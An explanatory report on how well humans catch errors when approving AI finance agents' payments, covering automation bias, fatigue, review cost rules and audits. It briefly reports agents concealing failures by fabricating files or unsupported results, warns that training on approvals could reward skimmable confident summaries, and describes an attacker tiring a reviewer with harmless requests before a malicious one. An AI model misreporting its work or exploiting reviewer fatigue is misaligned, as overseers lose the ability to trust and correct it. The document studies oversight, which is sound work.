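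If that holds in finance, ordinary maker-checker control has always had this weakness, because the checker starts from the maker's figure. The Citigroup trader in 2022 anchored on their own number. They expected to see 58 million, saw a field showing that number with a minus sign, and continued.

Approval fatigue is the gradual loss of attention that comes from approving many requests that are nearly all correct. Mitchell and colleagues describe users of coding agents who must keep approving prompts so that the agent can continue, and who after a while stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

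The same could happen in a payables department. Suppose a manager approves 200 requests in an afternoon and one request in 1,000 is wrong. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so a manager who approved everything unread would make no mistakes on roughly four afternoons out of five. Spending three minutes on each request would take ten hours.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. If an agent makes no mistakes during a quiet first month, its approvers could get used to checking its recommendations less carefully and continue to do so in the second month, even if it is then less reliable.

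Loss of skill takes longer to develop. Mitchell and colleagues discuss what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are for the rare case in which they have to step in. A controller who hasn't matched an invoice to an order by hand for three years may no longer know which mismatches are harmless, and a new hire may never learn.

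The AI-specific evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is mostly medical or preliminary. Two of the studies involve tasks that are not much like checking a cash forecast. An observational study suggests that doctors who perform colonoscopies risk losing skill after working with AI, and another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Accountants adapted to spreadsheets, which also removed much of their practice in arithmetic, and most departments would probably say the benefits outweighed that loss.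 Approvers most need to know what a normal payment looks like, and it is an open question whether approving payments all day preserves or dulls that skill.

The last reason reviewers miss mistakes is that there is too much to read. An agent can produce a plan, a record of its reasoning, and a list of the tools it used and their results faster than anyone can follow. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

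A treasurer who reads the agent's summary of an invoice but skips the emails behind it takes the same shortcut, which works as long as the summary is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files or reporting unsupported results.

Explaining an AI's recommendations doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch its mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on an AI too much, and reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. An approver can compare the bank account on an invoice with the one in a signed contract in a few seconds, but checking a 30-day cash forecast takes nearly as long as making one. An approver could therefore be fairly good at catching a changed account number but poor at catching a bad forecast.

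These problems can also affect how the software learns. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if a developer treats approvals as a sign of success when training or adjusting an agent, tired approvers will teach it to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk and don't report observing it. A company could look for it in products like Ramp's expense agents, which learn partly from staff behaviour.

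### What experiments have measured

The clearest figures come from breast cancer screening. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

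Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The drop is measured against cases where the AI's suggestion was right, and right suggestions may have raised scores, so wrong suggestions may not account for all of it. The same source cites more direct evidence of harm from a study of older detection software, in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had caught without it.

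The percentages aren't reliable estimates for payments. The radiologists could see the mammogram itself, whereas an approver may see only what the agent has written about an invoice. Thirty per cent of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a finance department would tolerate from its software, and people may be even less alert when mistakes are rare. But a treasurer with doubts can phone the supplier, while a radiologist has no equally quick way to confirm a reading.

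An experiment closer to finance used an AI model as the reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs that another AI had drafted about companies' financial statements. The experiment varied how many lines the reviewer could look up in the original statements, and tested each limit on 25 drafts with a planted error.

The reviewer caught none of the errors when it had no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. The samples are small, and the 95% intervals run from about 15% to 54% for one lookup and from about 28% to 69% for three. The difference between one lookup and three could therefore be chance, but the difference between none and nine is too large for that.

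*Counting the Bandages* states that the test shows nothing directly about people, who get tired and bored in ways that a model doesn't. But the zero is still a useful warning. A number that goes wrong between the ledger and the summary can look plausible in the summary, and even careful reading won't reveal the mistake. A person who approves payments from a summary alone is in the same position as the reviewer with no lookups.

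A catch rate also means little by itself, because an approver who rejected everything would catch every mistake. A company wants an approver who rejects wrong proposals more often than right ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a small pilot study on peer-to-peer lending, in which people lend to one another through a website. Participants followed correct AI recommendations significantly more often than incorrect ones, even when they got no explanation.

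The pilot also found that people tended to be worse at telling good advice from bad when the AI showed a predicted outcome with its recommendation, though their decisions were about as good overall. A pilot can't establish much, but the finding is relevant because treasury agents routinely show predicted outcomes. "Pay on day 10 and gain $4,156" may be more persuasive than "pay on day 10" without being more likely to be right.

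Some people in finance make the opposite mistake and ignore the software. According to *Managers versus Machines* (2022), Carter and Hersh (2020) worked with a large bank on predicting loan performance and found that most managers didn't change their beliefs when they saw what the algorithm had learned. Managers like these would reject a lot of good advice along with the bad.

Overriding a system is weak evidence of careful review. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a judge made bail decisions with and without recommendations from a risk-scoring tool. The recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the judge's overrides weren't necessarily correct. If finance staff change 4% of an agent's proposals, as in the earlier example of 1,000 invoices, their department would need to check whether the changes were improvements.

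Stevenson (2018) found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). This is almost the reverse of approval fatigue, in which people defer more over time. But judges decide cases one at a time and have strong views of their own, so payables staff with a queue to clear may well become more deferential instead.

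Researchers sometimes have to assume what share of payment errors human reviewers catch. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Under the main version's assumptions, AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and a human reviewer corrects 80% of those. Together they fix 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the detectable errors and none of the others.

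The 80% for human reviewers is an assumption. The simulation was also run with 60% and 100%, which would put the share of mistakes fixed at 48% and 80%, respectively. Any company that estimates its losses from an AI payment agent has to make the same kind of assumption, and using 100% because a person approves everything is the most optimistic option.

### Is imperfect review still useful?

Several findings suggest that reviewers do better than the radiologists' results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing tasks quickly and had no stake in the answers. All four that didn't find bias used experts on tasks that fit their work. Three of the nine also gave experts tasks similar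 to their real jobs, and found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest.

The survey concludes that much of the bias in earlier studies could come from participants who had no incentive to review properly. This is encouraging for finance, since a treasurer knows the company's accounts and could lose their job over a bad payment. But the mammography experiment also used experts on a familiar task, and wrong advice still made them much less accurate. The Citigroup employees who missed the $81 trillion error also had a strong incentive to catch it. Incentives and expertise probably improve the catch rate, but these studies don't show by how much.

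A person and an AI can also do better together than either would alone, provided they miss different things. In the SNAP simulation, 21 jurisdictions reached their target when reviewers checked only the cases AI had flagged, even if they corrected every flagged error. Adding ordinary checks of other cases raised that to 24, although reviewers corrected only 60% of flagged errors.

In that simulation, checking some cases the AI hadn't flagged helped more than handling the flagged ones perfectly. This result depends on the assumed rates and on people finding errors the AI can't detect. An approver who reads only the agent's summary will find few of these errors, because both are looking at the same information. Approvers contribute much more when they know something the agent doesn't, such as that the supplier's warehouse closed last month.

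Another argument for imperfect review is that it deters fraud. Suppose an employee submits forged invoices and an approver catches 30% of them. The employee has a 70% chance of getting away with one, but only a 17% chance of getting away with all five if they submit five (0.7^5). Someone who expects to lose their job or go to prison if caught may not submit even one.

Deterrence works only on people who fear getting caught and can't predict what the approver will check. A fraudster abroad who has taken over a supplier's mailbox risks little by trying again. And if an employee knows the approver never checks invoices under $10,000, they can submit forged ones for $9,000 indefinitely. Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as those in all three Citigroup cases.

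Approval steps also leave a record, which may be their most dependable benefit. The trader's review failed in Citigroup's 2022 trade, but the FCA could reconstruct the trade almost minute by minute, including which field the trader looked at and what it displayed. Citigroup could see from the record what to fix, and it cut its limit on a single order from $2bn to $250m within three days and added the missing block on baskets within eleven.

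An approval record has to include what the approver saw. If the log contains only "approved, 14:32", an investigator can't tell whether the approver ignored a warning or never received it.

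## When is human checking worth its cost, and what makes it work better?

Checking an AI's work is worthwhile when the losses it prevents exceed the cost of the reviewer's time, and finance teams already spend a lot of time on it. In July 2026, the planning-software vendor Datarails had Global Surveyz poll 270 CFOs and other finance leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees and $100m in revenue. Their teams spend 26% of the working week verifying or correcting AI output, according to ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*. This figure is presumably the leaders' estimate, not taken from timesheets.

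CFOs have reasons to check AI output. CFO Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List* reports that 56% of respondents said team members had received materially different outputs from the same prompt and data. If those outputs are figures for the same cash balance, at least one is wrong. Only 5% would send an AI-written report to the board without human review.

Datarails also sells a remedy, FinanceOS, which Fortune (2026) describes as a layer for governing the data that finance teams feed to AI and the financial models the AI produces. Datarails calls the product a "financial operating system", and its survey found that a third of respondents wanted to implement a "finance operating system".

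Sage, another finance software company, published a similar result from a survey of over 2,000 finance decision-makers. IT-Online's *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (2026) reports that "reconstructing, validating, and defending" AI output takes nearly 13 hours a week, and that 71% of respondents would reject a tool that was 99% accurate but couldn't explain its answers. That preference is reasonable, because a reviewer who can't see where a number came from may have to work it out again.

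The reports on these surveys don't state how much checking the same teams did before they had AI, or how much time AI saved elsewhere. Ten hours of checking still saves time overall if AI replaces 20 hours of work, but not if it replaces eight. People make mistakes too, and in Express Computer's *SAP Concur survey*, nearly 59% of finance leaders and CEOs said that errors in manual data entry needed correcting before anyone could use the data.

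*Counting the Bandages* offers a way to compare the time a tool saves with the time needed to fix the extra errors it lets through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to fix (18 ÷ 0.03).

### A rule for deciding what to review

The basic rule is to review an item when

error probability × catch rate × loss > cost of the review.

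Suppose a review costs $2, which buys about a minute and a half of a US financial manager's time, and 0.2% of the AI's proposed payments are wrong. If the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and the company would lose the whole payment, reviewing pays above

$2 ÷ (0.002 × 0.6) ≈ $1,667.

At a catch rate of 20%, human checking is worth its cost only above $5,000. All these figures are invented, but the table shows how strongly the result depends on them.

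| Share of payments that are wrong | Break-even payment, 60% catch rate | Break-even payment, 20% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $333 | $1,000 |
| 0.2% | $1,667 | $5,000 |
| 0.05% | $6,667 | $20,000 |

By this rule, a company should review the $240,000 invoice but not the $400 courier bill. The loss is often smaller than the payment, though, because an honest supplier will usually refund a duplicate. If the company recovers three-quarters of the money on average, the break-even payment rises from $1,667 to $6,667.

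False alarms also raise the break-even payment. If a reviewer wrongly stops 10% of good payments and each one takes a $20 phone call to clear, the average cost of a review rises by about $2. That doubles the break-even payment to about $3,330.

An AI's own confidence is a poor substitute for a measured error rate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy (80%) was close to the actual figure (78%), but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Stronger models now exist, and stating the relative costs and allowing reasoning first improved the choices of the two models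 tested this way. But an agent with a 0.2% error rate would have to distinguish 99.8% certainty from 99.9% to decide which cases to escalate.

Overestimating the AI's error rate is also better than underestimating it. In a simplified model in *Counting the Bandages*, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and checks for as long as seems worthwhile. A reviewer who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, including the time someone spends dealing with the extra mistakes, compared with about seven minutes for one who believes it is ten times less reliable. The paper also reports a test with an AI reviewer. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

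### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each payment separately, but one mistake can cause many others. If an agent stores a forged bank account for a supplier that bills $1,000 a month, every invoice falls below the $1,667 threshold, and the company could lose $12,000 in a year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds this effect to the calculation. If a company leaves a share *a* of actions unreviewed, each review costs *c*, and each unreviewed action does expected harm *h*, the cost per action is

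(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + β*a*),

where β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, the company should review everything when *h* is greater than *c* and nothing when it is smaller. In the book's example, *h* is only a third of *c*, but because errors spread, the company does best to review about a fifth of actions.

Fraudsters can also stay under a known threshold, and a 0.2% error rate that was accurate last year may be a poor guide to their next attack.

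The rule also uses only the average loss. Under it, a 0.2% chance of losing $5m counts the same as a certain loss of $10,000, but the $5m might be next week's payroll. A company has good reason to spend more than the average loss would justify to prevent a loss it couldn't recover from.

Some legal duties apply regardless of what checking costs. A CFO can't skip the evaluation of controls even if it costs more than it saves, and a company can't use the cost of screening to justify an illegal payment to a sanctioned supplier.

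Finally, the catch rate depends on how much the approver has to review. Suppose an approver catches 60% of errors when checking 100 payments a day but only 20% when checking 300. If errors are spread evenly, the approver catches the same number either way (100 × 0.6 = 300 × 0.2), so the company spends another $400 a day without catching more errors. If the 100 were the largest payments, checking all 300 is worse, because the approver catches fewer of the errors in the largest payments.

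### Choosing what to send to a person

The best-developed argument for asking people to approve fewer actions comes from a simulation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled a tiring reviewer who checks 125 actions that coding agents might propose, about two-thirds of them dangerous. In one version, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until it reaches 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions, that figure fell to 42%, even though the software let some dangerous actions past.

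Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. Turan also excludes problems where the truth eventually comes out, such as bank fraud, because there one can measure who predicts better. Payment errors often come out too, since a supplier who hasn't been paid will complain, so a finance department could measure how its approvers tire instead of assuming it.

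The simulation also suggests that an attacker could tire the approver on purpose. When the system escalated most routine actions, a malicious request that followed 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time. When the system escalated only about a quarter of them, the attacker needed roughly 100 harmless requests to have any success.

A company could respond to too many approval requests by restricting the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that, when an agent escalates too often, either narrows what the agent may do or brings in a second approver. The system also records the name of the person who gives each approval. Narrowing the agent's scope seems better, because a second approver looking at the same screen may add nothing, as at Citigroup. The paper acknowledges that its design can't ensure the quality of a person's judgement.

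Before switching an agent on, a company can work out how much reviewing it will create. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a percentage becomes a policy only when someone converts it into a number of cases. If an agent escalates 3% of 10,000 monthly payments and each escalated payment takes three minutes to review, someone needs 15 free hours a month.

### Giving approvers evidence the AI didn't supply

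A second check is most useful when it draws on different information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. (Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when systems are combined.) The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The equivalent in payables might be a credit note that never reached the AI agent. More software reading the same file wouldn't reveal the omission, but someone who knows that half the delivery went back to the supplier might notice it.

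When a company receives a request to change a supplier's bank details, it can get independent evidence by calling the supplier at a known number. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of such requests are forged and that a $20 call exposes 90% of the forgeries. The call is worth its cost if the company would otherwise send more than about $2,222 to the new account before anyone noticed a forgery. One call also protects every later payment to that account, so it is much better value than reviewing each payment.

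When there is nobody to call, the approver can supply the independent evidence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, to prevent anchoring. For example, a treasurer could write down roughly how much cash the company can spare before opening the agent's forecast. This takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users like such systems less, so it makes more sense for a $3m transfer than for 200 invoices.

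### Waiting before money leaves for good

A deliberate delay after approval gives someone time to find a mistake and stop the payment. The delay doesn't have to cost anything. If a manager approves the $240,000 invoice on day 9 and the bank sends the money on day 10, the company still gets its discount.

A delay helps only if the company uses it. For example, it could notify the supplier's previous contact during the day's wait that it is about to pay a new account, so the real supplier can object. It would also need to be strict about exceptions, because fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent and will get past any delay that urgency cancels. The case for waiting rests more on this kind of reasoning than on experiments, but waiting is one of the cheaper remedies because most invoices allow weeks to pay.

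### Measuring how well approvers check

A company can measure its approvers' catch rate by adding a few false invoices to the queue, blocking them from being paid, and counting how many the approvers reject. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed false invoice as a sign that the approver needs a break, a different task or more training.

*EduPanel* (2026) used this method on experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also often seemed to recognise a bad AI rating without changing their own. A finance department should therefore count rejected payments, because noticing a problem doesn't protect the company if the approver still pays.

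If an approver rejects 18 of 30 planted invoices, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 77%. In the earlier example, that would put the break-even payment anywhere between $1,300 and $2,460. Planting bad invoices may also change the catch rate by making the approver more alert. If 0.2% of real invoices are wrong and planted ones make up another 1%, the approver sees six times as many bad invoices as usual. This is a reason to plant errors all year instead of during one test week.

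Approvers may well see all this as surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. They give the same warning about tracking how long each approval takes and how often approvers disagree with the agent.

Random audits measure how many mistakes get past everyone. An auditor picks payments at random, including ones that nobody approved, and compares them with the contract, the delivery record and the supplier's confirmed bank details. In the food-assistance simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, checking unflagged cases raised the number of jurisdictions that met their target from 21 to 27, even when AI flagged every error it could detect.

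Some survey evidence suggests that better-documented companies make fewer mistakes. KPMG (2026) reports that 33% of organisations it classes as "assurance-ready" had reduced errors, compared with 6% of others. But the organisations reported this themselves, and KPMG sells assurance services.

### Rotation and practice without AI

Moving approvers between tasks should limit fatigue, and having them regularly do the work without AI should preserve the skill they need when the AI fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, drawing mainly on research into other kinds of automation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly notes that naming someone in an escalation table doesn't keep them in practice for rare failures.

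Rotation is difficult in a small team. A company with four accountants may have only two people who can approve payments, and rotating them could leave one person preparing and approving the same invoice.

Practice is easier to arrange, and it can also serve as an audit. If four people each match 25 invoices by hand every month, at six minutes per invoice, the work takes ten hours a month. The company can then compare their answers with the AI's on the same 100 invoices to get a rough, independent estimate of the error rate, using time it had already set aside for training.

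### Letting an agent earn more authority

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with little authority, and the company relaxes its approval rules as the agent proves reliable. How far it relaxes them depends on how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is. This approach is attractive because it bases the agent's authority on evidence rather than on a vendor's default settings or a manager's enthusiasm. Zhu and Cai call a similar principle "justified delegation". They would expand an agent's authority only where there is evidence that the authority has limits and that people can detect the agent's failures, recover from them and still control it. They present this as a guideline, not a certifiable score.

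The evidence takes a long time to collect. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is no higher than 0.2%, a company needs about 1,500 audited payments with no mistakes, according to the formula in *Counting the Bandages* (roughly three divided by the error rate). At 300 audits a month, that takes five months, and the AI provider may have updated the model by then.

Ordinary approvals are weaker evidence of an agent's accuracy than audits. If approvers have approved 1,500 payments without finding a mistake but catch only 20% of mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. An agent with inattentive approvers would therefore build a record with no known mistakes and appear to deserve more freedom.

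*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's capability (whether it can do a task) from its reliability (whether it succeeds consistently). A successful pilot mostly demonstrates capability. A clean record is also little evidence that the agent can resist fraud if nobody attacked it during the trial. A cautious company would extend the agent's authority one type of payment at a time, starting with repeat payments to accounts the company has already confirmed, and withdraw it after a serious error or a change of model.

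### Approve fewer payments carefully, or approve them all?

Finance leaders disagree about how much human checking to cut. In CFO Upside's *Can AI Keep Its Time-Saving Promise to CFOs?*, Alyona Mysko, chief executive of Fuelfinance, says there is "no return if you switch from doing every line to checking every line". She suggests that someone who used to check 3,000 rows could now check ten. Aaron Levine, CFO of Prophix, was describing agents that help update forecasts when he said that on his team "every action still goes through human approval", which keeps the process auditable. Both companies sell finance software, and neither executive was talking specifically about payments.

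For payments, the best argument for requiring fewer approvals is that the approver can give each remaining one more attention. The company in the earlier example has 700 invoices a month averaging $400 and 300 averaging $20,000. Approving all 1,000 at a minute and a half each takes 25 hours. If the approver skipped the small ones, the same 25 hours would allow five minutes for each large one, enough to open the contract and check the bank account.

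Human review can be worth its cost for large invoices but not for small ones. With the invented figures of $2 a review, a 0.2% error rate and a 60% catch rate, reviewing the 300 large invoices costs $600 a month and prevents $7,200 in losses, while reviewing the 700 small ones costs $1,400 and prevents $336.

The best argument for having a person approve every invoice is that nobody really knows these figures. Approving the small invoices too costs a company an extra $1,064 a month, which is cheap insurance against the possibility that an agent sends hundreds of small payments to a criminal. It also leaves no threshold for a fraudster to stay under, and every payment has a named approver. An approval routine is also easier to keep than to rebuild after staff have forgotten it.

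That insurance becomes expensive if it distracts the approver. If checking the 700 small invoices lowers the catch rate on the large ones from 60% to 50%, the company loses another $1,200 a month, more than the insurance costs. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much approvers tire, which a company could measure by planting errors in long and short queues. Whatever the result, there is a strong case for having a person confirm every new payee and change of bank details, because there are relatively few of them and a mistake affects every later payment.

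Batch approval may satisfy both sides. The agent prepares the 700 small payments as one run, and the approver sees the total, any unusual items and 20 invoices chosen at random. The approver can then formally approve every payment in perhaps half an hour, but will have looked at only a few, so the log should record which ones they opened.
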